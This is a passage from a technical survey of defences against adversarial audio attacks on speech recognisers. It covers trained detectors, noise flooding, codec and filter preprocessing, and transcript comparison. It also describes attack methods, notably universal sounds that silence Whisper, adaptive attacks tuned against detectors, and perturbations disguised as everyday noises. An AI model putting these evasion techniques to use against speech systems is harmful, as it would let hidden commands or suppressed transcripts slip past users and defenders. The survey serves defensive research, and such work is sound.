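The way they prepared the clips may have contributed. Their network needs inputs of a fixed size, so they padded every clip with zeros to 698 frames, the length of the longest recording. A one-second command fills only about 100 of those frames. A network trained on commands therefore never received sound in the remaining 600, and its weights for those frames are of little use on a seven-second recording. Padding can't be the whole explanation, though, because Petersen and colleagues cut all clips into 512-millisecond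 blocks instead, and their network still reached only 58%.

The results differ more in the opposite direction, where Samizade and colleagues report 82% and the thesis reports 52%. The higher figure looks like useful partial protection against an unfamiliar attack, while the lower one amounts to no protection. Petersen and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected the padding, but they had also used 20 frequency bands instead of Samizade and colleagues' 40, and slightly different training settings. The lower figure has more support because a third experiment with short blocks and 20 bands, described below, also gave a result close to guessing.

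### How a filter bank pools frequencies

The number and placement of the bands matter because they decide what the network can see. A filter bank turns the hundreds of bins in one STFT frame into a few band energies:

E(s) = Σ H(s, k) · |X(k)|², summed over all bins k

Here X(k) is the STFT of the frame and H(s, k) is the weight that band s gives to bin k. In the usual mel filter bank, each band is a triangle that rises from zero at the centre of the band below, peaks at its own centre and falls to zero at the centre of the band above. The centres are evenly spaced in mels. The cepstral coefficients then come from the logarithms of these energies:

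c(l) = Σ log E(s) · cos(πl(s + ½)/S), summed over s = 0, 1, …, S − 1

where S is the number of bands.

For audio with 16,000 samples a second, the mel scale runs from 0 to about 2,840 mels. The midpoint, 1,420 mels, is 700 · (10^(1420/2595) − 1), or about 1,770 hertz. So half the bands cover the range below 1.8 kilohertz, and the other half cover the range from there to 8 kilohertz. With 20 bands, the lowest is 190 hertz wide and the highest is 1,860. In 32-millisecond frames, whose bins are 31.25 hertz apart, the highest band merges about 59 bins into one number. Only one band is centred above 7 kilohertz.

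An inverted mel filter bank is the mirror image of the standard one, so half its bands lie above about 6,230 hertz (8,000 − 1,770). Seven of the 20 bands have their centres above 7 kilohertz, and the highest is only 190 hertz wide. This spacing would be poor for recognising words, but it gives a detector finer resolution at the frequencies where speech is weak and a perturbation stands out.

Nielsen and Tan tested this idea in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, the 2022 study of detection in noise. They trained almost the same small network on five kinds of cepstral features, computed with mel, inverted mel, equal-width, gammatone and inverted gammatone filters. Gammatone filters imitate the frequency response of the inner ear and, like mel filters, are narrowest at low frequencies. They took the clips from Samizade and colleagues'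 two sets and cut them into half-second blocks. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Trained on → tested on | Mel | Inverted mel | Gammatone | Inverted gammatone | Equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box → white-box | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.915 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| White-box → black-box | 0.576 | 0.946 | 0.694 | 0.932 | 0.692 |
| Black-box → white-box | 0.527 | 0.672 | 0.528 | 0.676 | 0.625 |
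| Black-box → black-box | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Both → both | 0.966 | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.986 | 0.979 |

The choice of features makes a modest difference when a detector is tested on attacks like those it was trained on, but a very large one when it is trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones. In that case, inverting the mel scale raises the AUC from 0.576 to 0.946. The two kinds of attack seem to have much more in common at high frequencies than at low ones.

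When the network is trained on black-box attacks and tested on white-box ones, even the best features reach an AUC of only 0.676. A plausible reason is that the black-box perturbations are louder. A network trained on faint white-box perturbations can detect stronger versions of similar traces in black-box clips, but training on strong perturbations doesn't require it to detect faint ones. AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the network must be ranking many faint attacks as less suspicious than ordinary speech.

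However, the size of the drop is uncertain. Petersen and colleagues trained a detector with inverted mel features only on black-box blocks, and it classified 86.9% of white-box blocks correctly. When they averaged the blocks of each clip, it classified 93.7% of whole clips correctly. On a balanced test set, a detector with 86.9% accuracy must have an AUC of at least 0.74, which is inconsistent with the AUC of 0.672. The two experiments used different selections from the same collection and different splits, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Inverted features performed much better than ordinary ones in both experiments, and that ranking is more trustworthy than any single figure for unseen attacks.

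### Speech, pauses and background noise

Nielsen and Tan also separated the white-box clips into speech and pauses. With inverted mel features, a detector trained and tested on pauses reached an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.944 for one trained and tested on speech. Ordinary mel features did worse on both, with 0.970 and 0.833. So a trained detector works best on pauses, as MEH-FEST does, but it does not depend on them. If an attacker leaves the pauses untouched, the detector still works fairly well on the speech, provided that the defender trained it on speech too. One trained only on pauses scored 0.823 on speech.

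Background noise removes much of this advantage. Nielsen and Tan mixed six kinds of noise into the white-box clips at several signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 decibels the noise is as strong as the speech, and at 20 decibels it has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. They trained each detector on the same kind and level of noise it was tested on, which is the most favourable case.

| Noise | Mel, 0 dB | Mel, 20 dB | Inverted gammatone, 0 dB | Inverted gammatone, 20 dB |
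|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.816 | 0.987 |
| Babble of voices | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.687 | 0.955 |
| City square | 0.539 | 0.934 | 0.682 | 0.969 |
| Speech-shaped noise | 0.540 | 0.824 | 0.747 | 0.968 |
| Cafeteria | 0.523 | 0.814 | 0.513 | 0.900 |
| Kitchen | 0.541 | 0.858 | 0.502 | 0.806 |

Some detectors do surprisingly well, given that even the mildest noise here is stronger than most of the white-box perturbations. Their performance seems to depend on how much of the noise lies at high frequencies. Kitchen noise has an unusually flat spectrum and fills the band that inverted filters focus on, and it is the only noise for which they do worse than bands of equal width. When Nielsen and Tan trained on clean clips and tested on all the noises together, no feature averaged more than 0.753.

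By contrast, Petersen and colleagues used cafeteria noise from a different collection, and their spectrograms suggest that it scarcely changed the higher frequencies. At 0 decibels, a detector with inverted mel features classified 64.7% of clips correctly when trained on clean audio and 95.8% when trained with the same noise. Training on five other kinds of noise gave 94.9%. A defender can therefore prepare for unfamiliar noise by training on a variety of other noises, as long as the unfamiliar noise leaves the top band fairly empty.

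In all of these experiments, the researchers added noise to finished adversarial clips but did not check that the clips still fooled DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner had found that very faint noise breaks their basic perturbations, so many of the attacks that the detectors missed at 0 decibels would probably have failed anyway. A meaningful security test would count only clips that still produce the attacker's phrase after the noise is added.

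### Keeping the whole spectrogram

Pooling a spectrogram into bands discards information. Petersen and colleagues also trained their small convolutional network on the full spectrogram. After training on white-box clips, this version recognised 92.8% of black-box ones, far more than with mel features and nearly as many as with inverted mel. It was also the most robust to noise it had not trained on, with 78.6% accuracy at 0 decibels. But it was slightly worse on known white-box attacks, and after training on black-box clips it classified only 65.8% of white-box ones correctly. A full spectrogram gives the network hundreds of values per frame instead of 20, and with so few clips it has more opportunity to learn accidental details.

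Li and Luo (2022), in *Adversarial Audio Detection Method Based on Transformer*, used a larger kind of network, a transformer. They divide the spectrogram into rectangular patches and tag each patch with its position in time and frequency. The transformer then compares every patch with every other one. Unlike a 2×2 kernel, it can directly relate a faint brightening in one pause to the same brightening two seconds later. A steady perturbation should produce this kind of repetition.

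Li and Luo report an accuracy above 96.5% for their transformer on white-box attacks, on black-box attacks and in noisy conditions. This is no evidence that it detects more than the small convolutional network, which had already passed 98% on known attacks in 2019, although the two tests may not be directly comparable. If the transformer has an advantage, it would be on unknown attacks, but the abstract calls those results "satisfactory" without giving a figure.

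### Learning the attack or learning the dataset

All these accuracies depend on what distinguishes the adversarial clips from the ordinary ones, which may be something other than the perturbation. In the white-box set, for example, Petersen and colleagues noticed that their network kept labelling certain adversarial clips as normal. These were all short recordings with the long target phrase, which should have been the easiest to catch. On inspection, 22 of the 100 clips in that group turned out to be ordinary recordings mislabelled as adversarial, so the network had classified them correctly.

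Samizade and colleagues, however, reported 100% accuracy for the same group. If the 22 files were already wrong, a detector that responded only to perturbations would have misclassified any of them in the test set. The test set held a quarter of the recordings, so the chance that it contained none of the 22 is about 0.2%. Perhaps someone mixed up the files after the experiment. Otherwise the network must have used some other property of these clips to classify unaltered speech as adversarial.

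Such properties are easy to create by accident. Mozilla distributes Common Voice as MP3 files, and MP3 encoding discards faint high frequencies. An attack puts energy back into that band. A network could learn to treat missing high frequencies as a sign that a recording is unmodified, and would then raise false alarms on unmodified, uncompressed audio. The size of Samizade and colleagues' network makes such a shortcut easier to learn. The network has about 7 million weights with inputs of 698 frames, and they trained it on 1,350 white-box clips.

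A random split between training and test data can inflate the classifier's score. Each recording in the white-box set appears in three adversarial versions, and each in the black-box set appears in nine. If a tester randomly assigns 70% of the files to training, 91% of the white-box attacks in the test set (1 − 0.3²) will have at least one other version of the same recording in the training set, as will practically all of the black-box attacks. The network can then score well by recognising recordings it has already learned to label as adversarial.

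Samizade and colleagues avoided this by splitting on the original recordings. Petersen and colleagues noted that the repeated recordings could introduce bias but left them in. Nielsen and Tan assigned clips by a hash of the file name, which makes the split reproducible but keeps clips from the same recording together only if the hash ignores the part of the name that identifies the target.

A fair split has to keep every version of a recording, and every block cut from it, together in either the training set or the test set. No speaker or microphone should appear in both. The ordinary class should contain the unaltered originals of the attacked recordings, saved with the same software and in the same format, so that the perturbation is the only difference within each pair. Neither of the datasets has these matched pairs, because Samizade and colleagues took their ordinary clips from other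 recordings.

Two further checks would show what the network has learned. The first is to add harmless noise to ordinary clips, matching the perturbations in strength and average spectrum. If the detector flags these clips too, it is detecting noise in general, which a simpler measurement could do. The second is to hold out an entire attack, along with the model it targets, and fix the threshold before testing on it. The rows of the AUC table with different training and test sets come close to this second check, so they better indicate how the detector would handle a new attack than the 98% and 99% results do.

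### Tests on other attacks

In *Multi-Spectrum Based Audio Adversarial Detection* (2022), Li, Ma and Luo retested Samizade and colleagues' network against three attacks on DeepSpeech. They set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary clips and counted how many adversarial ones it caught. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the network caught 84% of clips when the attacker changed a keyword and 85% when the whole sentence was changed. Against a black-box attack that combines a genetic algorithm with gradient estimates, it caught 54% for keyword changes and 85% for whole-sentence changes.

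The classifier did worst against an attack that perturbs only the parts of the clip that contain speech, catching 19% of keyword changes and 41% of sentence changes. This fits Nielsen and Tan's finding that mel features give a much weaker signal in speech than in pauses. MEH-FEST, which relies entirely on the pauses, caught 11% and 15% respectively.

Li and colleagues proposed a network that classifies short stretches of sound instead of whole clips, which gives it many more training examples. It caught 98% of the keyword changes made by the speech-only attack but only 56% of the sentence changes. They justify the design by arguing that an attack on a recogniser like DeepSpeech must alter every moment of the recording, because each output depends on the whole input. Their proof shows only that the gradient is nonzero everywhere, so an attacker can still leave the pauses unchanged, as the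 speech-only attack does.

The percentages need some caution because Li and colleagues describe the recordings as Mandarin speech from the AISHELL-1 corpus but label the results "Common Voice", and they do not say whether each detector had been trained on the attack it faced. Even so, their retest shows that a detector with 99% accuracy in its original publication can miss four in five attacks once the attacker moves the perturbation.

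All of these results concern DeepSpeech or a small command recogniser. No published study appears to have tested the same detectors on attacks against Whisper or another current speech recogniser, and the results may not carry over. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the model assigns a character or a blank to each short frame of audio. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes perturbations that transfer well between two newer CTC recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not to Whisper. It suggests that this is partly because Whisper has different input and output formats and a 30-second window, which includes unaltered sound on both sides of a perturbed segment. An attack on Whisper therefore needs a different perturbation, which may leave a different trace in the audio.

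Indirect evidence suggests that high frequencies still matter. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence against attacks that suppress part of Whisper's transcript. If these perturbations need high frequencies to work, inverted filters emphasise the right part of the spectrum for detecting them.

Other recent attacks may not add a hiss. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters speech features and uses a vocoder to turn them into sound. Its clips, made with the small version of Whisper, also work on the tiny and large versions. People who transcribed them got only about 5% of the words wrong. A network trained to find faint noise in natural recordings might find nothing in a clip produced entirely by a vocoder. It might instead learn to recognise the vocoder, and then flag every harmless synthetic voice.

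Trained detectors have received more attention in speaker identification. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, from 2024, presents a classifier that separates adversarial from ordinary recordings, and a new dataset of several attacks on several models. It also tries to identify the model under attack, which is possible only if perturbations carry marks of the model they target. Such marks could help an investigator, but a detector trained on attacks against one model may then miss attacks against others. No closely comparable detector for speech recognisers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Even in speaker recognition, neither of the two baselines in *NCCR* learns from labelled attacks.

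An attacker can also optimise against a trained detector. Because the detector is a neural network, an attacker who has a copy can compute its gradient and add its score to the loss, much as Travers and colleagues added their penalty on spectrogram changes. Neither Samizade and colleagues nor Nielsen and Tan tried this, so their accuracies apply to attackers who do not know about the detector. Networks that look for computer-generated speech in spectrograms have the same weakness. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), alterations as simple as a slight change of pitch, which listeners may not notice, can deceive them.

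## Filtering, compressing or adding noise to chosen frequency bands

A defender can test for adversarial audio by altering a recording slightly and checking whether the model's output changes, which happens far more often with adversarial recordings than with ordinary ones. The simplest version of this test needs only the model's output and no adversarial examples for training, so it avoids some of the problems of a trained classifier.

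### Why an adversarial answer is fragile

A keyword recogniser scores each word it knows and outputs the highest-scoring word. The gap between the two highest scores is called the margin. Faint noise shifts all the scores slightly, and the output changes if the shifts close the margin.

A clearly spoken "yes" usually scores well above the other words because many frames and frequencies provide evidence for it. An attacker often stops searching as soon as the target word has the highest score, so its lead is narrow. The attacker also fits the perturbation to the exact samples of one recording, so random changes to those samples are much more likely to weaken it than to strengthen it.

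Chang and colleagues used the same fragility of adversarial perturbations to defeat FAKEBOB by adding noise. A detector instead compares the model's outputs before and after the disturbance. The choice of frequencies matters because the disturbance should damage the perturbation but spare the speech.

### Six filters and codecs

In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tried this on a small convolutional network that recognises spoken commands with about 90% accuracy. Their test set had 1,800 clips from Alzantot's genetic attack and 1,800 ordinary ones, like Samizade and colleagues' black-box set. Their detectors run the network on the original clip and on a processed copy, and flag the clip if the two labels differ.

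The clips were processed in six ways. One was a band-pass filter, which removes frequencies above and below the main range of speech. Four were compression with MP3 and AAC, which are general-purpose formats, and with Speex and Opus, which are codecs for voice calls. The sixth method shifts the sound between the stereo channels and makes it 1% longer.

Rajaratnam and colleagues expected the voice codecs to do better than MP3. Speex predicts each sample from earlier ones with a filter that models the vocal tract, then stores the filter and a compact description of the prediction error. A perturbation unlike anything a vocal tract produces takes more bits to describe this way, so the codec is likely to distort it.

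In the table, precision is the share of flagged clips that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial clips that the detector flags. The false positive rates are calculated from these two figures as recall × (1 − precision) / precision, which holds for equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary clips.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% |
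| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Panning and lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| Vote, three of six | 96.1% | 88.1% | 3.6% |
| Vote, two of six | 93.5% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The band-pass filter rarely changed the label of an ordinary clip, but most of the attacks still worked after filtering. Enough of the perturbation must have been inside the speech range to pass through the filter. Speex compression caught more than twice as many attacks but also gave more false alarms.

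The six methods distort sound differently, so Rajaratnam and colleagues combined them by voting. Their first rule flags a clip if at least three methods change its label. Their second rule requires at least two, the threshold with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) when they tried every possible threshold on half of the clips.

Whether two votes are better than three depends on how common attacks are. In a test with 900 adversarial and 900 ordinary clips, requiring two votes instead of three catches about 28 more attacks and adds about 25 false alarms. If one clip in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier examples, the same change would catch about three more attacks per million clips and flag nearly 28,000 more ordinary ones.

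More complex combinations did not help much. Rajaratnam and colleagues trained decision-tree classifiers on all 84 output probabilities, 12 from the original clip and 12 from each processed copy. The best classifier caught 94.4% of attacks but wrongly flagged about one in eight ordinary clips.

The false alarms are less harmful than one would expect from their number, because most were on clips that the network had misrecognised anyway, probably because their margins were narrow too. The network labelled only 40.4% of the flagged ordinary clips correctly, compared with 92.7% of the unflagged ones. A telephone menu could respond to a flag by asking the caller to repeat the word, which would often correct a mistake.

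### The attacks that the vote missed

To find out why the two-vote rule missed some attacks, Rajaratnam and colleagues compared the average frequency of each adversarial clip with that of its unaltered source. The difference averaged 988 hertz for the missed attacks and 1,176 hertz for the detected ones. These are presumably increases, because a hiss has more of its energy at high frequencies than speech does.

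They conclude that the missed perturbations were concentrated at lower frequencies, where a filter or codec can't remove them without damaging the speech. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the perturbation within the speech range, but people hear well in that range, so the clip would probably sound noisier.

The frequency difference could also arise simply because the missed perturbations were slightly quieter, rather than lower in frequency. If the speech in a clip has an average frequency of 1,500 hertz and the perturbation is a flat hiss with an average of 4,000 hertz, the hiss raises the combined average by 1,000 hertz when it has 40% of the weight and by 1,175 hertz when it has 47%. The two groups also overlap heavily, since the gap between their means is less than half of either group's standard deviation.

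Some of the missed clips may not have been working attacks. In a follow-up experiment that used the same recipe, 128 of 1,800 altered clips still received their correct label. The first experiment counted all 1,800 as adversarial. If the same proportion failed there, about 64 of its 900 test clips never fooled the network, and their labels were less likely to change. The vote missed 79 clips in total, so it may have caught more than 91.2% of the working attacks.

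### Measuring how much noise it takes

The follow-up, *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018), replaced the filters and codecs with random noise and measured how much was needed to change the label. It should take less noise to change the label of an adversarial example than that of ordinary audio.

The detector starts with the network's label for the untouched clip. It draws a random whole number between −ε and ε for every sample in the clip and passes these numbers through a band-pass filter to confine the noise to the chosen band. It then adds the noise to the clip and runs the network again. If the label is the same, it raises ε by 50 and draws new noise. The first ε that changes the label is the flooding score, and the detector flags clips whose score is below a threshold learned from training clips.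 The samples are 16-bit numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so one step of 50 is about 0.15% of the maximum.

Rajaratnam and Kalita tested noise in four bands, each 2 kilohertz wide, as well as unfiltered noise. They left out the 128 failed attacks and tested on 856 adversarial and 900 ordinary clips. The false positive rates are again calculated from the other columns, adjusted for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of clip.

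| Noise | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 89.8% | 93.1% | 10.1% |
| 0–2 kHz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 11.9% |
| 2–4 kHz | 88.3% | 92.5% | 11.7% |
| 4–6 kHz | 86.3% | 92.5% | 14.0% |
| 6–8 kHz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 19.1% |
| All five combined | 91.8% | 93.5% | 7.9% |

Noise flooding gives its worst results in the top band, above 6 kilohertz, although that band was very useful to MEH-FEST and to classifiers with inverted filters. Those detectors look for added energy, whereas noise flooding tests the network's output, which depends mostly on the lower frequencies that carry the words. Noise in the top band has to be much stronger before it affects the output, and the scores of adversarial and ordinary clips then overlap more.

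The combined detector passes the five scores to XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence and adds up their results. The detector's F1 score is 0.926, compared with 0.924 for voting with filters and codecs. The difference is too small to favour either method, especially as the two experiments treated failed attacks differently.

### One clip through the procedure

A hypothetical example shows how the scores arise. An attacker alters a recording of a caller saying "yes" so that the network outputs "no". The detector first floods the band from 0 to 2 kilohertz with noise.

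| Noise limit ε | Probability of "no" | Probability of "yes" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.38 | no |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | no |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.44 | no |
| 150 | 0.41 | 0.48 | yes |

The label changes at 150, so the flooding score is 150. Noise values spread evenly between −150 and 150 have a root-mean-square level of 150/√3, or about 87. The filter keeps a quarter of their energy, which halves the level to about 43. This is very little noise: if the speech has a level of 3,000, the noise that undid the attack is about 37 decibels weaker.

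The detector then repeats the procedure with the other kinds of noise. The search stops at 2,000 if the label has not changed. The next table adds an ordinary recording of "yes" for comparison.

| Noise | Altered clip | Ordinary clip | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100 | 900 | 350 |
| 0–2 kHz | 150 | 1,100 | 450 |
| 2–4 kHz | 250 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 4–6 kHz | 450 | 1,900 | 650 |
| 6–8 kHz | 900 | 2,000 | 800 |

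The altered clip scores below the threshold on four of the five detectors. Rajaratnam and Kalita also tried combining the detectors by vote, and requiring four votes to flag a clip worked best on their training clips. That rule would flag the altered clip and pass the ordinary one, which gets no votes.

The detector runs the network 38 times on the altered clip and 147 times on the ordinary one, counting the first run on the untouched clip. Ordinary clips take longer because they withstand more noise, and they make up nearly all the traffic. If the defender uses voting, the detector can stop raising ε once a score can no longer fall below its threshold, which would reduce the 147 runs to 51. That is practical for a small keyword network but takes a lot of computation for a large speech recogniser.

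An attacker who knows about either test can keep searching after the target word has the highest score, until the word's margin over the alternatives is as wide as in ordinary speech. Neither 2018 experiment included such an attack. Both papers acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks on image classifiers defeated combinations of weak defences. Carlini and Wagner's results give some idea of how much louder the perturbations might need to be, since theirs had to be about 10 decibels louder to resist noise.

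### From single words to whole sentences

When a model has only a dozen possible outputs, a defender can treat any change of label as a sign of attack. But a full speech recogniser may write "a" instead of "the" after the slightest disturbance, so the defender has to measure how much the transcript changes. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) describes a detector that adds faint random noise, transcribes the clip again and flags it if the change exceeds a threshold. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) applies the same idea inside the recogniser, adding noise to the raw scores the decoder uses to choose the text. WaveGuard uses a range of audio transformations instead of noise.

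All three detectors assume that the altered transcript depends on a perturbation fitted to one recording. Some attacks on newer recognisers instead use a single sound that works on almost any recording, and that sound may not be as fragile.

### A burst of static that silences Whisper

Whisper writes its transcript as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and finishes with a special token that marks the end of the text. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found short sounds that make the model produce this end token first, which leaves the transcript empty however much speech follows.

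Each of these sounds lasts 0.64 seconds and is added before the speech rather than over it. The attack is white-box, but the attacker needs to run the search only once. Raina and colleagues made a sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, and these silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of test recordings not used in the search. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The few recordings that were not silenced were mostly long, and even their transcripts became much shorter.

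The sounds are easy to see in a spectrogram. Raina and colleagues show a block of fairly even brightness at the start of the recording, dimmer than the speech after it and covering the whole frequency range. They expect it to sound like static. Not every attack of this kind looks the same. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) applies the method to language models that accept speech, and its spectrograms show stronger, more concentrated patches of energy when the search has no loudness limit. A strict limit made the sounds fainter but hardly reduced their effect.

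MEH-FEST would probably miss the block of static despite its brightness, because any pause after the first 0.64 seconds is free of the added sound. Applying the same measurement only to the opening of the recording should make the block obvious. Raina and colleagues capped the block's samples at 0.02, and flat noise spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02 is about 42 times as strong, in amplitude, as the faintest noise that MEH-FEST's threshold can detect. But recordings often begin with a door closing or a microphone being switched on, so this check would need testing on real openings.

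An attacker can also make the sound quieter. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* reports that, with the sound capped at 0.005, the attack still silenced 100% of recordings on tiny.en, the smallest English-only version of Whisper, and about 98% on small.en, two sizes up. With a cap of 0.0025, these figures fell to 74% and 9%.

The same work tests an easier goal, partial suppression, where the end marker only has to appear within the first few tokens. On tiny.en, a sound capped at 0.00125 rarely produced an empty transcript but raised the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) from about 38% to 97%. The sound is 24 decibels quieter than Raina's limit, so its block in the spectrogram would be much harder to see in a recording with background noise. The search did not converge on small.en, so it is unclear whether partial suppression helps against larger versions.

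Another weakness of these sounds is that one made for a single version of Whisper did nothing to the others that Raina and colleagues tried, because each version represents the end marker differently. They suggest that a defender could transcribe every recording with several different models, though they consider this computationally demanding and uncommon in practice. Running tiny.en beside a larger version would add little computation, and an empty transcript from only one of them would be a strong sign of an attack. But when Raina and colleagues trained a single sound against four versions at once, it silenced 95% of recordings on tiny.en and 98% on medium.en, but had no effect on the two versions between them in size. An attacker who knows both models can therefore sometimes defeat this check.

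### A low-pass filter in front of Whisper

For the silencing attack on tiny.en, with a cap of 0.005, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* gives results for a Butterworth filter, a common low-pass type with a smooth transition:

gain(f) = 1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)^(2n))

Here f is the frequency, f_c is the cut-off frequency, and n sets how steeply the gain falls (n = 5 in this test). The filter reduces a sound by 3 decibels at the cut-off.

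| Cut-off | Silenced recordings | Word error rate, attacked | Word error rate, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 56.9% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 99.7% | 56.4% |
| 7.25 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
| 7 kHz | 35% | 79.5% | 56.2% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| 5.5 kHz | 68.5% | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| 5 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.3% |

With a cut-off of 7 kilohertz, the filter stops the attack from silencing about two thirds of the recordings. It changes the strength of everything below 6 kilohertz by at most 1 decibel, so most of the sound's energy still reaches the model. The attack fails because it also depends on frequencies around 7 kilohertz, even though they have little weight on the mel scale that Whisper uses.

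Lower cut-offs remove more of the sound but work less well, which is puzzling if the filter is only deleting the attack. The drop from 68.5% to 35% is too large to be chance variation among the 250 test recordings. The drop may be specific to the one sound tested, and another sound might have a different best cut-off.

Of the two best settings, a cut-off of 6.5 kilohertz looks more useful than one of 7. An empty transcript counts as a 100% error. Without the empty transcripts, the average error calculated from the table is about 55% at 6.5 kilohertz, much the same as for clean speech, and about 68% at 7 kilohertz. The attack therefore still damages many of the transcripts it fails to suppress at 7 kilohertz.

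The clean-speech column is only crude evidence that filtering does not reduce accuracy. A word error rate of 57% is far too high for tiny.en on recorded talks. The same model, without an attack, has a rate of about 37% in other tests in the paper, and Raina and colleagues measured 5.4% on a later release of the same collection. Differences in punctuation or capital letters may have counted as errors. An increase of half a percentage point is negligible at a rate of 57%, but for a recogniser with an error rate of 5% it would mean a tenth more mistakes.

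Filtering had also shown promise against DeepSpeech, an older target. Rajaratnam and colleagues cite a 2018 student project by Lemmond and Fitzgibbons in which a low-pass filter restored the original output for 90% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks but noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

Mu-law compression, by contrast, did not protect tiny.en. Telephone systems use it to store each sample in 8 bits instead of 16, with fine steps for quiet samples and coarse steps for loud ones. The rounding error is therefore small in quiet sounds, and for an opening sound capped at 0.005 it would be roughly 28 decibels weaker than the sound. Rounding every sample to the same coarse steps is harsher. Rajaratnam and colleagues cite an experiment in which rounding to multiples of 256 restored the correct word in 63.8% of Alzantot's attacks. This rounding would turn most samples of the quiet opening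 sound into zeros, but it would also damage quiet speech, and it was not among the defences tested on Whisper.

### Attackers who prepare for the filter

The filter test used one sound, one small model and an attacker who didn't know about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could include it in the search, since a filter is easy to differentiate, or keep the sound below 6 kilohertz. It isn't known how much louder or longer the sound would then have to be. The test also didn't cover partial suppression.

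More recent attackers do prepare for such treatment. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) describe reusable opening sounds that work on several families of speech recogniser, including when a loudspeaker plays them near the microphone. They simulate the distortions of real rooms and equipment while searching for these sounds, which they say partly prepares the attack for filtering and re-encoding. Steady white noise of moderate strength hardly reduced the attack's success, but short clicks and claps on top of the sound reduced it noticeably. The researchers suggest deliberately adding such bursts at the start of each recording, though they give no figures for this defence and expect it to cause some errors on ordinary speech.

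Liu and colleagues also shape the sounds to resemble everyday noises such as notification tones, car horns and air conditioning. A defender who looks for an even block of static may see only what looks like a car horn. But the attacker reuses the same sound, so a service that receives many recordings could compare spectrograms of the first second of each and look for near-identical ones. Liu and colleagues propose this check, but warn that genuine notification tones would cause false alarms.

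Another defence is adversarial training, which means retraining the model on attacked recordings. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that the silencing attack causes an error rate of 99.5% on an undefended small Whisper model, and that adversarial training brings the rate close to that of clean speech. Retraining requires access to the model's weights, which a customer of a transcription service doesn't have.

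### Removing an attack without reporting it

A filter doesn't flag attacks, so a normal transcript gives the service no sign that someone tried to suppress it. If the filter fails, as it did for about a third of recordings at the best setting, the transcript is empty and the service may treat the recording as containing no speech. An attacker can keep trying new sounds without anyone noticing.

The defender can turn the filter into a detector by running the recogniser twice on each recording, once with the filter and once without. In the test on tiny.en, 1.5% of clean recordings had an empty transcript without the filter, so a rule that flags a recording when only the unfiltered transcript is empty would have had a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. With a cut-off of 7 kilohertz, the rule would have caught about 65% of the attacks.

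For the remaining attacks, the empty transcript is evidence of an attack. Raina and colleagues confirmed that Whisper's speech-detection test never classified an attacked recording as silent. A service could therefore flag any recording that contains speech by that test but has no transcript, without running the recogniser again. This rule catches only complete silencing. Partial suppression leaves some words in the transcript, and an attack that substitutes a false sentence leaves a transcript of normal length.

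## Transforming the audio and comparing two transcripts

To catch an attack that substitutes a false sentence, *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes every clip before and after a transformation and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. Both transcripts come from the same unmodified recogniser, and the defender needs adversarial examples only to set the threshold.

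### How far apart two transcripts are

WaveGuard measures the difference with the character error rate:

CER(a, b) = edit distance between a and b / length of the longer transcript

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text keeps the result between 0 and 1. Both pairs in this table follow examples from Hussain and colleagues.

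| Clip | Transcript | Transcript after transformation | Edits | Longer length | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | how is the weather | how is the wether | 1 | 18 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial | hey google | this is no place for you | 19 | 24 | 0.79 |

For the ordinary clip, the transcripts before and after the transformation differ by one letter. For the adversarial clip, turning the first transcript, "hey google", into the second means keeping five of its ten characters (the h, the space, an o, the l and the final e), changing the other five and adding 14 more. The second transcript matches what the speaker said, so the transformation both exposed the attack and reversed its effect.

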